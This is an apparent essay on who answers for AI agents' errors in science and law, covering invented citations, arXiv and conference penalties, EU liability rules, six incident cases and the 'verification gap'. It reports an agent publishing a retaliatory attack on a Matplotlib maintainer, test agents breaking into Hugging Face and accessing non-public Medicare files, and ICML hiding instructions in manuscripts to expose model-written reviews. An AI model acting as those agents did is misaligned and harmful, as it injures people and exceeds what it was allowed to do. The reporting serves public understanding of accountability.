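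The 0.1% is probably too low. The search covered the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals take declarations in a cover letter or an online form that readers never see. It also left out papers whose authors disclosed using AI for research rather than writing, so we can learn little from it about agents. Many authors may have used AI only to polish their English, and the adjective count can't separate them from authors who let a model write the paper. He and Bu also did not know when each journal's policy began, and some papers probably predate it. But even if the search missed three out of four disclosures, the rate in early 2025 would have been under 2%.

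About two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since about 70% of the journals had one, that is roughly the share to expect if the policies had no effect, although journals differ in how many papers they publish.

Authors have reasons not to disclose that an agent did some of their work. They are unlikely to be caught, and disclosure may make some readers trust them less. Mirończuk describes a 2023 experiment in which Paweł Niszczota and Paul Conway asked 402 Americans about a researcher who delegated part of a project. The participants thought it less acceptable to delegate to a language model than to a doctoral student, and expected the model to do worse work. They were not scientists, and editors might react differently.

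Disclosing that an agent did the work also doesn't show whether anyone checked it. If the biologist writes that an agent analysed her data, readers learn only what to be careful about.

### Invented references and the penalties for them

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. These invented references are useful for studying carelessness because they are easy to check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections, and conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references. A study in *The Lancet*, reported by The Next Web, found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and in one in 277 in early 2026, about ten times the rate.

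The most severe well-known penalty is arXiv's. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use this server to post papers before peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples, as quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a leftover chatbot note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers from their experiments. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator must flag the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal.

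Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would need a peer-reviewed venue to accept their papers before arXiv would. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some authors will face this requirement, depending on the offence, and that it typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers. He did not say how many suspensions there had been.

Some researchers were outraged. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked how an author could verify a citation in a language he doesn't read, or on technical material that only his co-author understands, according to Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Miller is raising Levy's objection on a small scale. But anyone can check that a cited paper exists, and arXiv's examples are errors that anyone could catch. Judging whether a cited paper supports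 a claim takes expertise, so for that it makes sense for each author to answer for their own part.

arXiv's code of conduct makes every author fully responsible for the whole paper, yet its practice partly concedes Levy's point. If a team of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv will not suspend them all. CERN Courier reports that it will leave the collaboration to find and punish the member responsible, and may then suspend that person itself. In a team of five, joint responsibility is more reasonable, because it gives each author a reason to ask whether anyone has checked the references.

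Conferences have begun to act too:

- The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected submissions without further review when referees found invented references. In final checks for its 2026 conference, ACL still identified more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work.
- ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced for 2026 that it would reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without saying so.
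- ICML, another, rejected nearly 500 papers in March 2026 because an author who was also serving as a referee had used a language model after agreeing not to. The organisers had hidden instructions in the manuscripts that made models insert telltale phrases into their reviews.

NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, was more lenient. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero reported 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from the 2025 meeting. The organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. But when Dietterich announced arXiv's ban that May, he said that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

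The NeurIPS organisers have a point, because an invented reference does not show that an experiment went wrong. But a reader who cannot check the experiment depends on the authors' care, and an invented reference is good evidence that they lacked it. A clean list does not show that authors were careful, because they can use software to confirm that every reference exists without reading any of the papers, and the threat of a ban gives them good reason to. Sigurðsson says that arXiv's own detection tools quickly become outdated as users adapt to them.

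Employers could impose heavier sanctions. American federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive. Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI to do research without reviewing its output is reckless, and that a scientist whose agent fabricates data should answer for it. They admit that this may seem harsh, since supervisors do not usually take full blame for a student's fraud, but reply that otherwise nobody would be responsible. That alone would be a poor reason to blame someone, and it risks creating the scapegoats Danaher worried about. The recklessness test is fairer because it would spare a scientist who had seriously tried to check the output. Resnik and colleagues would like clearer guidance on where recklessness begins, as no one has yet established how much checking is enough.

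Research integrity specialists welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Submissions had doubled in two years, and Gault (2026) reports that moderators were struggling to keep up. On 1 October arXiv therefore began limiting each author to two papers a month, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which relays a report in *Nature*. The limit restricts how many papers people can sign, whether or not they have read them. arXiv still received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

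## Who has answered when an agent caused harm

arXiv and the journals can penalise only people who want to publish with them. Courts can reach almost anyone, and they had to decide who answers for a machine's mistakes long before AI agents existed. In 1972 an American appeals court held State Farm, an insurance company, to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. If the computer "does not think like a man, it is man's fault", the judges wrote, in a passage quoted by Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

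An AI system cannot own money or appear as a defendant, so a court that wants someone to pay for harm must still find a person or an organisation. In law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, such as an estate agent who signs a lease for a landlord. Software is not a person, so courts have mostly treated it as a tool. A Canadian judge adopted the rule in Sookman's textbook that whoever uses a tool is ordinarily responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own.

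### What an injured person has to prove

The details differ between countries, but a claim usually rests on one of five grounds.

- Agency: people answer for what their agents do within their authority, and employers for wrongs their employees commit on the job. The claimant must prove the relationship and that the act fell within it. With software, the claimant instead shows that the defendant was using it for the defendant's own business.
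- Negligence: the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the damage.
- Product liability: a manufacturer pays for damage done by a defective product, however careful it was. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.
- Contract: the claimant must prove what the other side promised, that it broke the promise and what this cost.
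- Professional duty: a court or regulator can sanction a lawyer or doctor who breaks the profession's rules, even if nobody lost money. Some penalties require proof of bad faith.

The biologist would struggle to win a claim in contract, negligence or product liability. Her university's contract with the agent's developer probably warns that results may be wrong. To prove negligence, she would need evidence of how the developer tested the agent, which only the developer has. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases unless the defendant took responsibility for the advice. Her loss is a year of work, which product liability traditionally doesn't cover.

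### Europe's new rules on defective software

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, EU laws that each member state has to write into its national law. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove fault. If a claimant showed that a developer or user had breached a relevant duty, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

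The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Business groups had argued that it duplicated other rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that companies and victims would now face different rules in every country.

The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and extends the definition of a product to software, according to the European Parliament's summary. Software counts even if customers use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains.

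A claimant still has to prove a defect and a causal link, but the directive makes both easier to prove. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a court can order the company to hand over evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. A patient injured by diagnostic software would therefore not need to explain how an opaque model reached its conclusion.

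The biologist would gain very little from the directive. Only natural persons can claim, so her university cannot. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not property or data that people use only for their profession. The withdrawn directive did not have these limits and might have given the university a better chance.

Many countries were going to miss the deadline. When Eversheds Sutherland reviewed their progress in the autumn, only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve others had started, and thirteen had reported no significant progress. Germany had taken significant steps by late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland's government said it would be on time but had not published even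 a draft five days before the deadline.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured person generally can't use it against a private company, though they may be able to sue the state for the delay. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, so the two sets of rules will coexist for about ten years. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products too, but it does not expect to report until late 2027.

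### Whether an AI system could be a legal person

All these rules place responsibility on a human being or an organisation behind the machine. Some people have proposed making the machine itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the next year. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind and declared that AI systems did not need legal personality.

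Supporters of legal personhood for agents point out that companies are legal persons too. An agent with its own account could compensate people even when nobody can show that its maker or user was careless. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein went further in 2024, arguing that if future systems with goals of their own could own property and make contracts, they would benefit from trading with people and have something to lose by fighting them.

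Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people would use electronic persons to escape liability. A company could give its riskiest work to an electronic person with no money, and victims would win judgments that it could not pay. Companies already try this with subsidiaries, but courts can sometimes hold the owners liable. Courts can also disqualify or imprison a subsidiary's directors, whereas an electronic person might not have any.

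Courts have long treated ships almost as offenders. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel* because its captain had attacked other vessels, even though its owners were innocent. This legal fiction works because a ship is valuable and officials can seize it in port. An agent may be one of thousands of identical copies, and selling it would raise nothing for the victim. To compensate victims, the agent would need an account holding real money, and that account would matter much more than the agent's legal status. The imaginary bonded agent could compensate its users under an ordinary contract without being a legal person.

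In the United States, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and also to such things as animals, rivers or land. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and stop AI systems from owning property, running companies or marrying. Its supporters want to make sure that people cannot blame a machine for what they did with it.

The bans keep responsibility with people, but they may be easy to get around. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under existing American company law, someone could set up a company, write rules that put a program in control, and then leave the company with no human members. The bans would permit this because the legal person would be the company. The bans also don't help a victim who cannot find out who was running the agent.

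### Six cases

The table compares six cases. Only the last three involved AI agents rather than chatbots and other simpler tools, and no court has settled who is liable in any of those three.

| Case | Party identified | Who answered | On what ground | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | The airline, from the start | The airline | Negligent misrepresentation | About 15 months |
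| Invented citations in *Flycatcher* | The lawyer who filed them | The lawyer and his client | Professional duty and bad faith | 8 months to judgment, 16 to the award of costs |
| Deloitte's report | Deloitte, from the start | Deloitte | Its contract with the government | About 3 months |
| The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer | An anonymous operator | Nobody by name | None | About a week until the operator posted a statement |
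| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Its own investigation, and public pressure | 9 days to the likely culprit, 46 to the full reports |
| Medicare | OpenAI, through its own review | OpenAI | An apology, and questions in parliament | 83 days to notification |

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling. According to Business Law Today, an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the refund.

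Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Sookman explains that Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, that it had made the statement negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that Moffatt won $650.88 in damages in February 2024.

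The decision settles less than one might expect from how often lawyers and journalists cite it. Sookman adds that, according to the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, Air Canada had not used AI to build the chatbot. If so, the tribunal only applied the old rule about programmed computers. The airline also gave no evidence about how it had tested the chatbot, and apparently did not rely on any terms that disclaimed liability. A developer that presented such evidence and relied on such terms might win.

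The tribunal was also protecting a consumer who had asked a simple question. A research agent's developer would reply that the biologist is a professional, that it had told her in its terms to check the results, and that no reasonable scientist would plan a year of work around an unchecked list. That argument would be hard to answer, even though she cannot check the results herself.

### Lawyers and invented citations

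Courts have dealt far more often with lawyers who cite cases that a language model invented. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions about such filings. He had found about 712 by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

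New cases seem to be declining. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline to better models and tools. The recent figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. In Canada, however, another database shows an increase from 104 decisions in 2025 to 146 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

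Most of these decisions did not punish a lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. The median sum was $3,000 among lawyers' entries that gave one.

American federal courts can punish lawyers under Rule 11, which says that a lawyer who signs a document vouches that they have made reasonable inquiries. Nobody else can do this for them. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a lawyer in New York who let other people file papers through his account that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One of the papers still contained a chatbot's note about its "revised and more coherent version". A judge recommended sanctions, partly because the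 lawyer had abandoned duties that he could not delegate.

The *Flycatcher* case, a trademark dispute in New York, went much further than the usual fine. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he tried to file. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client had presumably relied on him much as the biologist relies on her statistician.

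Judges have often been more lenient with lawyers who took responsibility for their errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. In another case, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and told her that candour would probably have reduced the penalty. An agent cannot earn this leniency by confessing, because a judge has no larger penalty to spare it.

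At the other extreme, in November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases and then made false statements to the judge who asked about them. According to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026), she had also misrepresented seven real cases. Such errors are harder to catch than invented cases, because somebody has to read the case to see that it does not support the argument. She had paid none of the more than $647,000 she owed in judgments and penalties.

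Courts are unusually good at finding this kind of mistake because the other side's lawyers are paid to look for it and a clerk can look up a citation in a minute. Even so, some judges have missed invented cases or introduced them. Charlotin lists a murder defendant's appeal in Georgia in which both a prosecutor and a trial judge had relied on invented cases. The state's Supreme Court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and sent the case back to the lower court.

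### Deloitte's refund

In 2025 the Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalize unemployed people who miss their obligations. After the government published the report, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the subject, noticed that it credited colleagues with works they had never written. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

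In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that its staff had used a language model. The firm agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee but did not say publicly that the model had caused the errors. The government could easily tell who was responsible, because it had hired one firm, which had put its name on the report.

The department insisted that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. They may have been sound, but readers could not tell this from the refund. Rudge argued that a report with such faulty foundations could not support its recommendations. He had found the errors through his own expertise. He had no contractual right to complain, and nobody owed him anything for the work.

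### An agent whose owner stayed anonymous

Matplotlib is free software that scientists use to draw graphs, and volunteers maintain much of it. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the software faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it because the project had reserved that task for people learning to contribute. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and used his past work against him.

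The agent later posted an apology, which had the same defects as Copilot's. About a week after the attack, someone who claimed to run the agent published an anonymous statement. This person called the project a social experiment and denied having told the agent to attack anyone. But the instructions they released had encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. The operator can share the blame without having foreseen this particular victim, just as a dog's owner can when it bites someone.

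Shambaugh might have had a defamation claim if the post contained false statements of fact. But he would first have needed a court to order internet companies to identify the operator, and a volunteer has little reason to spend thousands of dollars on that. He eventually got an account of what had happened only because the operator chose to give one.

The same affair produced a second false claim with a different outcome. The technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the attack that quoted Shambaugh using words an AI tool had made up. He complained, and within days the site withdrew the article and its editor apologised under his own name. Ars Technica has an editor, an address and a reputation, so Shambaugh knew where to complain and the site had good reason to respond.

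### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

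OpenAI had created and deployed all 700 agents, so it answered for all of them, and nobody needed to decide which ones deserved the blame. It investigated, paused part of its training for two weeks and let outsiders examine what had happened. An American senator opened an inquiry in September. These responses gave the public an explanation, which is a large part of what people want from accountability, but OpenAI did not have to defend it in court.

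The Medicare incident began when an OpenAI agent was looking for public statistics on spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. On 19 June, the agent gained access to non-public files in a service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

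Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach, using documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, until 10 September. Its email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

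The email acknowledged that an OpenAI model had entered the system, but it presented the incident mainly as a weakness in the agency's service and recommended that the agency investigate. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared its findings sooner. It told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The government set up a taskforce, and the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

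Services Australia apparently did not know that anything had happened at Medicare until OpenAI told it. Only OpenAI had the evidence, and it had known for at least 29 days before it sent the email. Hugging Face, by contrast, had noticed an intruder, and an explanation followed within days. A victim can find the right defendant quickly when the work carries a name, as a signed brief or a consultant's report does. When an agent leaves no name, the victim may depend on its operator to look for the harm and admit it.

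### What compensation does not repair

Moffatt got some money back, but the chatbot's advice about fares was still false. The biologist, if awarded damages, still would not know which of her forty genes really respond to the drug. A court can sometimes replace a bad claim, as when an appeals court sets aside an order that rested on invented cases, but somebody still has to redo the work.

The prospect of liability could still make agents' claims more reliable if it persuades operators to be careful. Whether it does depends on how much they expect to pay. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, each of whom loses $650, and ten of them sue and win. The company pays $6,500 for errors that cost its customers $650,000, and it may well find that cheaper than fixing the chatbot.

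The lawyers' cases give a rough idea of how well deterrence works. A New York court imposed a widely reported $5,000 penalty for invented citations in June 2023. By Vaquill AI's count, American cases involving lawyers then rose from 4 that year to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Lawyers were also using AI far more, and nobody knows how many careful filings there were, so the penalties may have prevented some mistakes, but clearly not enough for a judge to stop checking citations.

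Lawsuits are also a slow way to deal with errors that machines can produce in bulk. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that another AI output may cost almost nothing, while somebody has to examine each disputed one individually. Moffatt's dispute over one wrong answer took 15 months.

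## The verification gap and how large it is

Research has the same imbalance. An agent can give the biologist a new list of genes every morning, but she needs a year to test one. Mo calls the distance between scientific output and people's ability to verify it the "verification gap". She calculates that agents could widen it by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years.

### What the gap consists of

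Suppose the agents at a research institute produce 100 data analyses a month. A statistician needs eight hours to check one properly, and the institute's statisticians can spare a total of 320 hours a month, so they can check 40. The verification gap is the 60 analyses they don't have time to check. In general, if people and agents produce N results and each takes c hours to check, qualified people with H hours for checking can check H/c results, and the gap is N − H/c.

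The size of the gap doesn't tell the institute how much trouble it is in. If 5% of the analyses are wrong, about three of the 60 unchecked ones are wrong. Those three could each cost a scientist a year's work, or nothing at all if nobody acts on them. To estimate the damage, the institute needs to know four things:

- Volume: how many results people and agents produce.
- Cost of checking: how many hours of qualified time one result takes.
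- Error rate: what share of the results are wrong.
- Harm: what it costs when people act on an error that nobody caught.

The size of the gap and the expected number of unchecked errors can move in opposite directions or grow at different rates. Suppose the institute switches to agents that produce ten times as many analyses and get only 0.5% of them wrong. The gap grows from 60 analyses to 960, but the expected number of unchecked errors rises only from three to about five.

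### How little scientists checked before agents

In 2012 Matthew Makel and colleagues estimated that only about 1% of the articles in 100 leading psychology journals since 1900 were attempts to replicate an earlier study. Referees had read many of the others but had not repeated the studies.

Three years later the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. While 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were on average about half as large.

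Some of the 64% of findings that did not replicate may still be true, because a repeat can miss a real effect if its sample is too small or its participants differ from the original ones. The replication rate also depends on which studies people choose to repeat. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals on average, and 13 of them (62%) replicated.

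Mo cites the 36% as evidence that verification was already failing. It is better evidence of the error rate than of the verification gap. Makel's 1% comes closer to measuring the gap. Mo also cites a 2016 *Nature* survey in which more than 70% of about 1,500 researchers said they had failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. One failure in a career was enough to count, so the survey is a poor guide to how many experiments fail to replicate.

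### Mo's extrapolation

Mo starts from METR's "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Mo adds a faster rate of every four months for 2024–25 and projects both rates over 60 months:

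- Doubling every seven months gives 60/7 ≈ 8.6 doublings, and 2^8.6 ≈ 380. Mo rounds down to 2^8, which is 256.
- Doubling every four months gives 60/4 = 15 doublings, and 2^15 = 32,768.

She assumes that people's capacity to check stays constant, and therefore treats these factors as the growth of the gap.

The answer changes enormously with the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) put it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over five years, doubling every 131 days gives a factor of nearly 16,000, and doubling every 89 days gives about 1.5 million. (METR corrected a mistake that affected its measurements in March.)

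A more basic problem is that a time horizon measures the length of a task rather than the number of results. METR explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. An agent whose horizon rises from four hours to eight can attempt harder work, but how many results it produces depends on how often people run it and what they are willing to pay.

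A longer horizon also means fewer failures on work of a given length. An agent with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a one-hour task, while an agent with an eight-hour horizon has a much better chance of completing the same task. Mo's calculation counts this improvement only as growth in the gap, although the improvement also lowers the error rate.

The horizons have become hard to measure. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or longer. In March, METR had also estimated that correcting for uncertainty about the tasks' true lengths could reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of zero to 60%.

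The trend is more reliable than the individual figures, and Mo needs only the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A steady trend in AI time horizons need not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

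Software is also an unusually favourable field. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent has to use a computer by looking at the screen. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI show a much slower rise between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff reportedly found none of the designs useful. Software cannot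 mark such work, so progress on it matters a great deal for the verification gap, but METR's original time horizon measured very little of it.

### What happened when output rose

Mo's other assumption, that people's capacity to check stays constant, is easier to test because software companies record who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the shared code.

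The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

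From these figures, we can roughly estimate that about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review in early 2025. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. The number without review grew about ninefold while volume tripled, because it started small and reviewers fell behind as output grew.

The company's capacity to check also grew. People reviewed about 211 of the 310 pull requests, up from 89 of the original 100, and commented on about 65, up from 39. But many of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment, and the records cannot show how closely those reviewers had read the code or whether they could fairly be held responsible for it.

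The number of pull requests is also a poor guide to how much AI people use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on the company's main AI tool rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. An estimate of output based on the growth in AI use would have been about twelve times too high.

The company merged 85% of pull requests by the end, compared with 91% before, and the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. This is only mildly reassuring, because the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and developers usually reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues consider the figures evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they could not measure defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also gave its developers unlimited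 AI budgets, so output may have risen more there than it would elsewhere.

Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of it. The difference disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, even though projects merged them faster. The number of comments doesn't show whether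 a reviewer understood the code.

### How much of the new output people use

A company can merge twice as much code without giving users twice as much to rely on. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

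Developers who used the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions. In four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that people hold up the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, finished output is

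Y = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is human effort. If both start at 1, then Y is 1. If A grows without limit while H stays at 1, Y approaches 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Even unlimited code would therefore increase finished software by only 26%.

If this is right, the number of commits greatly overstates how much code needs checking, because much of the extra code never reaches anyone it could harm. But the study did not measure how long people spent reviewing, and developers may have released less for other reasons, such as a lack of demand. It also measured software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

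### Submissions and referees at machine-learning conferences

Conferences cannot leave work waiting this way because they promise authors a decision by a fixed date. NeurIPS received 1,678 papers in 2014 and 21,575 in 2025, nearly thirteen times as many. In 2025 it had about 20,500 reviewers, roughly one per paper, so each reviewer has to write about four reviews if each paper needs four.

A reviewer who knows the subject may manage that, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the growth in submissions has left many papers with reviewers who are inexperienced or specialise in something else. NeurIPS also does not expect reviewers to verify every line. A conference can therefore give every paper its full number of reviews while the quality of the checking falls.

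In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested the consistency of its peer review by sending some papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, then each rejects about half of the papers the other accepts. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

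Both tests and much of the growth in submissions came before agents could write papers. The submission totals do not show how many of the recent papers agents wrote. The tests also cannot measure how many errors referees missed, because two committees can agree on a paper and both be wrong.

### What a thorough check costs

Kirgis and colleagues tried a much more demanding check. They took a research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

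The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing equipment and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. But both papers received clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial data sets and abandoned them too soon. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the author who graded its paper called a "huge leap".

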